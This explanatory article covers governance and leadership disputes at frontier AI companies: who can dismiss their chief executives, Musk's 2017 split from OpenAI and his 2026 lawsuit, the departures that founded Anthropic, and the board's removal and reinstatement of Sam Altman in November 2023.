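# Leadership crises at AI companies: removed chief executives, staff revolts and departing engineers

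## Who can remove the head of an AI company, and what staff can withhold

A leadership crisis at an AI company is a dispute over who runs it, in which the chief executive may lose the job or much of the staff may leave. The disputes that have drawn the most attention took place at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. The leading American and British ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns.

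Since 2017, boards of AI companies have dismissed chief executives, though OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back within days of dismissing him in November 2023. Employees have signed petitions and threatened to resign, and engineers have left to found or join rivals. Companies have also tried dividing the top job between two people. The outcome of these disputes depends partly on who has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and partly on whether staff will stay, since a company whose researchers leave in protest may have little left to run.

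### Boards and their duties

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a board of directors manages the company or oversees the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year. The directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss them at any time by majority vote, with or without a good reason. An employment contract may entitle a dismissed executive to money, but it does not let them keep the job.

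A chief executive usually also sits on the board. The other directors can dismiss the chief executive but generally cannot remove them from the board, because only shareholders can remove a director. In most companies, this takes a simple majority of the votes. A dismissed founder who holds or can gather that majority can therefore replace the directors, and the new directors can reverse the dismissal.

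Directors owe the company a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interest above their own. In an ordinary Delaware company, that interest is essentially the long-run value of the shares. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake, so a dismissed chief executive seldom has a strong case against the dismissal itself.

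A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and they often choose their own successors. If they neglect that purpose, the state's attorney general, not an investor, can take them to court.

A public benefit corporation falls somewhere between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is hard to enforce because only shareholders can sue over it, and Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in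 a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The structure mainly protects directors who choose caution, since investors cannot easily sue them over a safety decision that cost money.

Suppose a chief executive insists on releasing a profitable model that the directors think is dangerous. Directors of an ordinary company could dismiss the executive, but they would want to justify this as protecting shareholders in the long run, for instance from lawsuits. A nonprofit's directors could cite their mission alone. Directors of a public benefit corporation could give either reason, but they could also lawfully keep the executive and release the model.

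### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its head is an employee whom Alphabet's management can replace, like the head of any other division. DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own who could vote on the decision. Any contest for control would be over Alphabet itself, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 put their combined voting power at just over half.

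Meta's AI lab is also part of a larger company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company but controls about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Meta's directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then vote them out and have their replacements reappoint him, so their power to dismiss him means little without his consent.

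Musk has gone further at SpaceX. He held 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to go public in May 2026 (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). His Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of the filing. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to Fortune (2026). Fund overseers who objected to the plan wrote that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to lose the job.

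Founders with large blocks of votes are common in technology, but their boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss them, as governance experts pointed out in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. The difference from Meta is small in terms of votes but larger politically, because a hostile Meta board could dismiss Zuckerberg until he replaced it, and he would have to do that in public.

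### OpenAI

No single person holds a majority at OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies have given a body with a public mission the power to choose directors.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26%. The company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive, currently Sam Altman. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Under those terms, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment (Delaware News, 2025).

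According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shares and the Foundation opposed a removal with its 26%, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. They also could not choose the replacements. Investors who disliked the dismissal of a chief executive therefore could not quickly remove the whole board responsible by voting.

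The Foundation has strong formal powers, but its board and the company's have mostly the same members, including Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, as Stokel-Walker noted. If the Foundation wanted to overrule the company's board about Altman, most of its directors would be overruling a board on which they also sit.

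The overlap matters because the two boards have different duties. As Foundation directors, these people owe loyalty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. As company directors, they may also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security issues, where the agreement with California lets them consider only the mission. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security issues", as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained, so it is unclear whether directors could consider the effect on investors when deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive over safety.

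If directors disagree with Altman about one model, Kolter's committee can halt its release without removing anyone. Kolter testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's counterpart to the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 with a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a purpose and not for the benefit of particular people. The Trust at first chose one of five directors and was later to choose a majority.

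Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the other three seats through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this share follows the split among public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, and lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, are two of the seven, so the other five could outvote them. People who bought shares in the public offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), will usually not affect the result of a vote.

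Under Delaware's default rule, four votes on a full board of seven would be enough to dismiss Amodei. The trustees control four seats, but in late October 2026 one of them was empty, so their directors made up only half of the sitting board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest. Even if he couldn't break a tie over his own job, the tied vote would have left him in place.

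The trustees can fix that by filling the seat. A more lasting limit applies to one of their four directors, the "designated" director. If the Trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of the company's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei is to sit on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the trustees wanted her brother out and the designated director did not, the trustees could count on three votes and the founders' directors might cast three the other way, so the staff might end up choosing who casts the deciding seventh vote.

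An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also raised doubts about the Trust, drawing attention to a provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. Even if the Trust's powers were secure, much would depend on who the trustees are. The founders helped select the first ones, and trustees now elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

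### What staff can withhold

Anthropic's employee vote is unusual. At most companies, staff have no say over the board beyond the votes their own shares carry, which are usually few. They can withhold their work, but how much that costs them depends a good deal on how the company pays them.

AI companies pay much of a senior researcher's salary in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them over time. Under a common four-year schedule, no shares vest during the first year, a quarter vest at the end of it, and the rest vest in monthly instalments. An engineer with a grant of 48,000 shares who resigns after 18 months keeps 18,000 and forfeits 30,000. This makes leaving expensive, but a rival keen to hire the engineer can make up the loss with its own grant.

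Staff who own shares in a private company often cannot sell them until there is a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors, usually at a price and up to a limit that the company has agreed. Someone who resigns a month before the sale may miss it. A pending offer also gives employees a financial interest in who runs the company, because investors who doubt the new leadership may lower the price or withdraw. Once the company is listed on a stock market and the usual restrictions on early selling expire, employees can sell their vested shares on the exchange and no longer need the company to find them a buyer.

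California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, makes it easy for researchers to join a competitor as soon as they resign. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost all non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after they leave. The main exception covers people who sell a business. Since 2024 the ban has applied regardless of where the employee signed. British courts enforce non-competes that they find reasonable, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London.

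Rivals have good reason to hire quickly. Few people have directed the training of a frontier model, because few companies have trained one. They learned much of what they know by doing it, such as why a long training run fails or which promising ideas did not work, and a newcomer cannot learn that from documents in a week.

Still, employees who leave cannot take everything they worked with. The company keeps its computing power, which is hard to replace. According to Axios, SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month. The company also keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that define the model. An employee who copies them risks a lawsuit and possibly prison. The same applies to training data, code and other trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because the company keeps it confidential. Employees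 keep their general skills, and California courts will not bar them from a new job merely because they might use a former employer's secrets there. Lawyers argue case by case over where general skill ends and a secret method begins.

For these reasons, a board may not worry much if one researcher threatens to leave and start a company. The threat is far more serious when many people make it together and a rival with spare computing power has offered to hire them all.

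Key-person risk is the loss an organisation would suffer if one person or a small group left. Suppose three engineers at a lab know how to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips, and all three resign halfway through. The lab still has its chips, data and half-trained model, but their replacements might need a month to restart the run. If the lab's computing bill were as large as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, it could pay as much as $1.25 billion for that month and make little progress. A chief executive who has never worked on a training run can pose the same risk if those engineers would leave too.

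## The fight to lead OpenAI and the departures that formed Anthropic, 2015 to 2021

OpenAI's first leadership dispute came in 2017, when its founders planned a for-profit company that could raise far more money than their nonprofit. They could not agree on who would run the company or own most of it. Elon Musk left the board a few months later. At the end of 2020, a group left OpenAI for different reasons and started Anthropic.

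### A nonprofit short of computing power

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk chaired the board with Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Brockman and Sutskever, a prominent AI researcher from Google, built the lab.

Most of the evidence about the next two years is in emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal, which became public because Musk later sued. OpenAI (2024) published a selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, and Musk's lawyers picked other passages to show that his co-founders had deceived him.

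Before the launch, Musk doubted that OpenAI should be a nonprofit. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity, would probably be better. He still became the lab's largest early backer. OpenAI announced at the launch that he had committed to giving as much as $1 billion over time. He testified in 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and that OpenAI would not exist without him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI counted less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

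The lab depended on Musk more in 2017 than those totals suggest. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation that November, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash.

By then the founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, with the equipment costing about $12 million. He expected hardware spending to rise exponentially each year after that. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can reason at least as well as people in every field, would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

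Brockman recorded in the same month that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that evening that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event."

### Musk's terms

Over the next six weeks Musk asked for most of the new company's shares, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. According to DW, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had early on asked for 90% of the equity. On 4 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60%.

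Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Investors in the first funding round, of whom he would be by far the largest, would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three, who in practice would be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 members and probably 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would be a quarter of the total, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

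A rule in the same email could have kept his control from fading. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree before anyone new could join. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked new members and preserved his majority. The rule also covered removals, which would have made his appointees nearly impossible to remove.

Musk told jurors that he had intended his majority stake to shrink quickly as more investors came in, Bloomberg Government reported. He may well have meant it, but the email included no way for the others to make it happen. Altman testified that Musk said he needed control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen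 to the company if Musk died while in control, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

Brockman testified that he feared Musk would hit him at a meeting in August 2017, when Musk got up and stormed around the table after the others rejected his proposal, Piedmont Exedra reported. Brockman also recalled that Musk wanted the larger stake partly to pay for a settlement on Mars. The deal still came close to happening. In mid-September, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered the planned new company, a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

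### Sutskever and Brockman object

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment the day before. They wrote that they were willing to give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to work with Musk, but that they had been careless about what his control could mean for the world.

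Their main objection was that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They cited his demand to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated being chief executive. OpenAI's founders had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could become a dictator through AGI, and the two men saw no reason to create the same danger with Musk.

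Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". A threat to resign would be effective in 2017, when the lab had little besides a few dozen researchers, but much less so once it had a system that others could continue building. They therefore wanted the company's structure to limit Musk's power from the beginning.

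Sutskever and Brockman credited Altman with standing up to Musk when they had not, but wrote that they could not fully trust his judgment either. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they told him, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had led them to neglect the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them either to start something of their own or to keep OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

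According to Musk, his co-founders agreed to a deal and then went back on it. He testified that they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as many shares as possible, Bloomberg Government reported. The email partly supports him, since its authors conceded that money had influenced them and that they had held back their concerns until the last moment. But in the same message they offered to give up their equity, which is hard to reconcile with the motive Musk described.

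### How Musk left

Musk had less control over the nonprofit than he had asked for in the new company. As a donor, he could stop giving but could not vote anyone out. In early October, through Zilis, he asked for two more board seats. He also wanted Sutskever and Brockman to promise to stay for a time, and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they later left. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified that the requested commitment was for two years and that Musk's quarterly donations never resumed. The others did not accept the terms, and they did not resign.

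Brockman's journal entries from November 2017 are the most damaging to his side. He wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out" and predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk's lawyers quoted parts of the journal in a court filing.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and argued that Brockman had been worrying about a lie he would have told if he had accepted Musk's terms, which he never did. That is a fair reading of some of the lines, but it does less to explain the remark about honesty, which concerned the founders' continuing wish for a for-profit without Musk. Brockman denied under oath that he had ever promised Musk that OpenAI would not create a for-profit.

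The same entry ranked the founders' options: first a for-profit company with suitable controls, then a nonprofit with a lot of money, and third "us quitting and doing our own thing". OpenAI also acknowledged that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong.

Musk now argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the others refused. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that either things would change or he would publicly reduce his association with it. He left the board in February, citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. The conflict was real, as he had already helped recruit the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla. He had also told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company,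 that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. Asked about this in court, he said people should be free to work where they want.

In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%". He told his former colleagues to raise billions of dollars a year or forget it. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. Altman became its chief executive, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI had replaced Musk as a backer without giving anyone the control he had wanted, but it now depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

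### The 2026 trial

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of taking his donations for a charity and then turning it into a business that made them rich. He sought damages, to be paid to the nonprofit, of up to $134 billion according to Bloomberg Government, or $150 billion according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which would have ousted OpenAI's chief executive without a board vote.

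OpenAI (2025) moved in October 2025 to end the case before trial, arguing that no charitable trust existed for Musk to enforce, that he had no standing to sue over one, and that he had filed his fraud claims after the three-year deadline. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in January 2026, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and the trial opened in Oakland in late April.

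Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, so he needed to show that he had discovered the alleged wrong no earlier than about 2021 or 2022. But in emails from 2017 he had discussed a for-profit company in detail. According to The Star, he testified that he had known of those early discussions and that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He said he realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) judged that this account did not hold the jury's attention, and pointed to old tweets, emails and term sheets suggesting that he had felt betrayed years earlier.

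On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026).

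The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to Musk. He called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In mid-June, The Next Web (2026) still described the appeal as only a stated intention. It will be hard to win because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

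At the trial, Musk and OpenAI's leaders agreed under oath that in 2017 they had discussed a for-profit company in which he would have held a majority stake. They still disagree about how long he meant to keep control and what Altman told him about the nonprofit's future.

### The departures that formed Anthropic

By 2020 Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research. He had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that later led to ChatGPT. Daniela Amodei was vice-president of safety and policy. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years, together with "a handful" of colleagues.

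The Amodeis' five co-founders at Anthropic were Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3; Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had worked with OpenAI on how models improve with size; Sam McCandlish, who had also worked on that problem; Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks; and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. Others followed in the next few months, and later press accounts usually put the whole group at about a dozen or slightly more.

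Dario Amodei has since told interviewers that the group believed models would keep getting better as developers used more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe, so a developer had to work on safety from the start. He has denied that they left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed selling AI, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He questioned how OpenAI's leaders were commercialising AI and whether he could trust them to put safety first. He thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's.

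OpenAI's public account was friendlier and mentioned no dispute. Its announcement wished the group well and said their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, but Anthropic later became one of OpenAI's main commercial competitors. The boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without their rivalry, according to *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. The evidence about this split is thinner than for the events of 2017 because it consists largely of what each side chose to tell the public. OpenAI had reason to reassure Microsoft and its remaining staff, and Amodei has since had reason to present his company as the safer one.

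The group had no obvious way to replace Altman. The nonprofit's board still controlled OpenAI and chose its own members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on it, and none of Anthropic's future founders did. The group could have tried to persuade the other directors, or threatened to resign together, but a new chief executive would still have inherited the Microsoft agreement and a staff that had not chosen to work for the Amodeis.

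Leaving was easier, and the Amodeis were better placed to do it than either side had been in 2017. Musk had money then, but OpenAI's team did not want to follow him to Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had the team and considered quitting, but had not found anyone else to pay for the computers. The Amodeis had a team that had already built a leading model together, and they knew wealthy people who worried about AI safety and might fund them.

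Five of the seven co-founders co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. Four, including Kaplan and McCandlish, also co-wrote its paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how far a language model's errors will fall as it gets more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The formulas let them estimate how much better a bigger model would be before paying to train it, which is useful to a company with little money. The co-founders had also worked together for years, and Amodei and Olah had written about AI safety together at Google before either joined OpenAI.

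Anthropic's founders had to leave behind GPT-3, the code that trained it and the supercomputer Microsoft had built for OpenAI. They also started without OpenAI's customers or Microsoft's money. In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and long-standing donor to AI safety research. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy had earlier funded OpenAI.

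Anthropic's funding round was more than three times what Musk gave OpenAI in total, but about an eighth of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. Anthropic had to rent its computing power, and within a year it raised another $580 million.

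## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman and takes him back, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Over the next four days, the company had two interim chief executives, and nearly all its staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving it.

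The order of events is fairly well established because the board's statements, the staff letter and many of that weekend's text messages are now public. The directors' reasons are less clear, since they gave almost none at the time and most of what they have said since comes from memory.

### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. Three had left by the summer: Zilis, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and former congressman Will Hurd, who was running for president. That left Altman, Sutskever, board chair Brockman and three outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

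Removing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, compared with five on a board of nine. In a sworn deposition in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". By November 2023, he and the three outsiders had exactly four votes. If one of the outsiders had backed out, a three-three tie would have kept Altman in his job.

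Investors could not outvote the four directors. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to PYMNTS, but had no say over who sat on the nonprofit's board. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, the four could also remove Altman and Brockman from the board.

### Friday to Sunday

Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, citing evidence at Musk's trial, that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. In the same document, they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

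Around noon on Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him, according to a timeline Brockman posted that evening. The other directors had not invited Brockman to the call. About twenty minutes later, they told him that he had lost his board seat.

OpenAI (2023) publicly attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process". The board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated. Murati would run the company while the board looked for a permanent successor, and Brockman would stay on as president, reporting to her.

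Brockman quit that afternoon, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Three more people then quit, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday angry investors were pressing for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or the company's financial, business or safety practices. This left employees without a reason that seemed serious enough to explain the dismissal.

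OpenAI's executives met the directors and warned them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, more or less, that it would be consistent. His testimony came two years later, but the staff letter had quoted the remark within days. Toner had a point about governance, since a nonprofit board that believed the company was endangering the mission could rightly let it fail. But she was talking to people who had spent years building the company, and the board had not told them what the danger was. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that he "definitely" did not think she was right that weekend.

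On Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed handing OpenAI to a competitor. Sutskever recalled a board call on which Toner described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know who had approached whom, though press reports that week said OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei. The directors then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. As Sutskever remembered it, the Anthropic group was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify, and the talks ended very quickly.

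Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the proposal and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He confirmed at the 2026 trial that the meeting had taken place, according to The Star. His recollection of the other directors' views deserves some caution because he was the only board member who opposed the proposal.

By Sunday Altman was negotiating his return, and Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was trying to rehire him (Fortune, 2023). That day the directors issued a second statement, in which they called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", again without giving an example. Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was not putting her name on a text, which Field took to be this statement.

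Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she wrote that they were "directionally very bad". She told him the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted someone other than her as the new chief executive that night. She described their choice, Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, as "rando twitch guy". Altman asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. The messages are good evidence of what he and Murati believed, but they include the directors' side only as Murati relayed it.

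Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday morning, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men "now work for Microsoft", but they returned to OpenAI later that week. PYMNTS reported that Shear promised to investigate how the board had removed Altman, a process he said had "seriously damaged our trust".

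### The staff letter

Murati was the first to sign a letter from employees to the board. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported more than 500 signatures. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The signatories began by calling OpenAI the world's leading AI company. They told the directors that the way Altman was dismissed and Brockman was removed from the board had "jeopardized all of this work", and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". DailyAI printed the full text.

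Much of the letter concerned the weekend's talks. The signatories wrote that OpenAI's managers had listened to the board's concerns and repeatedly asked for specific facts, but had never received any written evidence. The managers had then suggested that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board. The signatories accused the directors of "negotiating in bad faith" and of replacing Murati against the company's interests within two days of their first decision. They also quoted the remark that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

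The letter ended with a threat that the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, which was a large part of what made the threat believable. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted the demands in full. The current directors had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board a few months earlier.

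The signatories objected to the process and the lack of proof, but they did not say that Altman had been candid with the board. The directors had written evidence that they had not shown to the staff, a 52-page memo from Sutskever full of screenshots. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who was the first person to sign the letter.

Sutskever signed too, although the letter demanded his own resignation as a director. He said publicly on Monday that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had never meant to harm OpenAI. At the 2026 trial he described his call for Altman's reinstatement as a "Hail Mary", or last desperate attempt, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. In his deposition he denied having worried about losing his shares.

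Murati told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". But early on Monday she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the letter. She also asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI.

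### The terms of Altman's return

Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were three of the four remaining directors, and they could have stayed on the board. Neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote them out. The venture capitalists who now supported the staff were considering legal action, but they had a weak case because OpenAI had warned investors in writing that its mission came before their profits.

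The three negotiated instead, and late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Brockman came back with him. By Wednesday, Shear was no longer in charge, after about three days in the role.

Altman and Taylor set out the terms on 29 November in messages that OpenAI published. Taylor would chair a new board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Murati became chief technology officer again. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. The new directors would commission an independent review of what had happened.

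The staff did not get everything they had demanded. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the board did not appoint Hurd. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, so for a few months the chief executive had no vote on the board that supervised him. The outgoing directors had secured the review and kept both men off the board, so their defeat was less complete than it is commonly portrayed.

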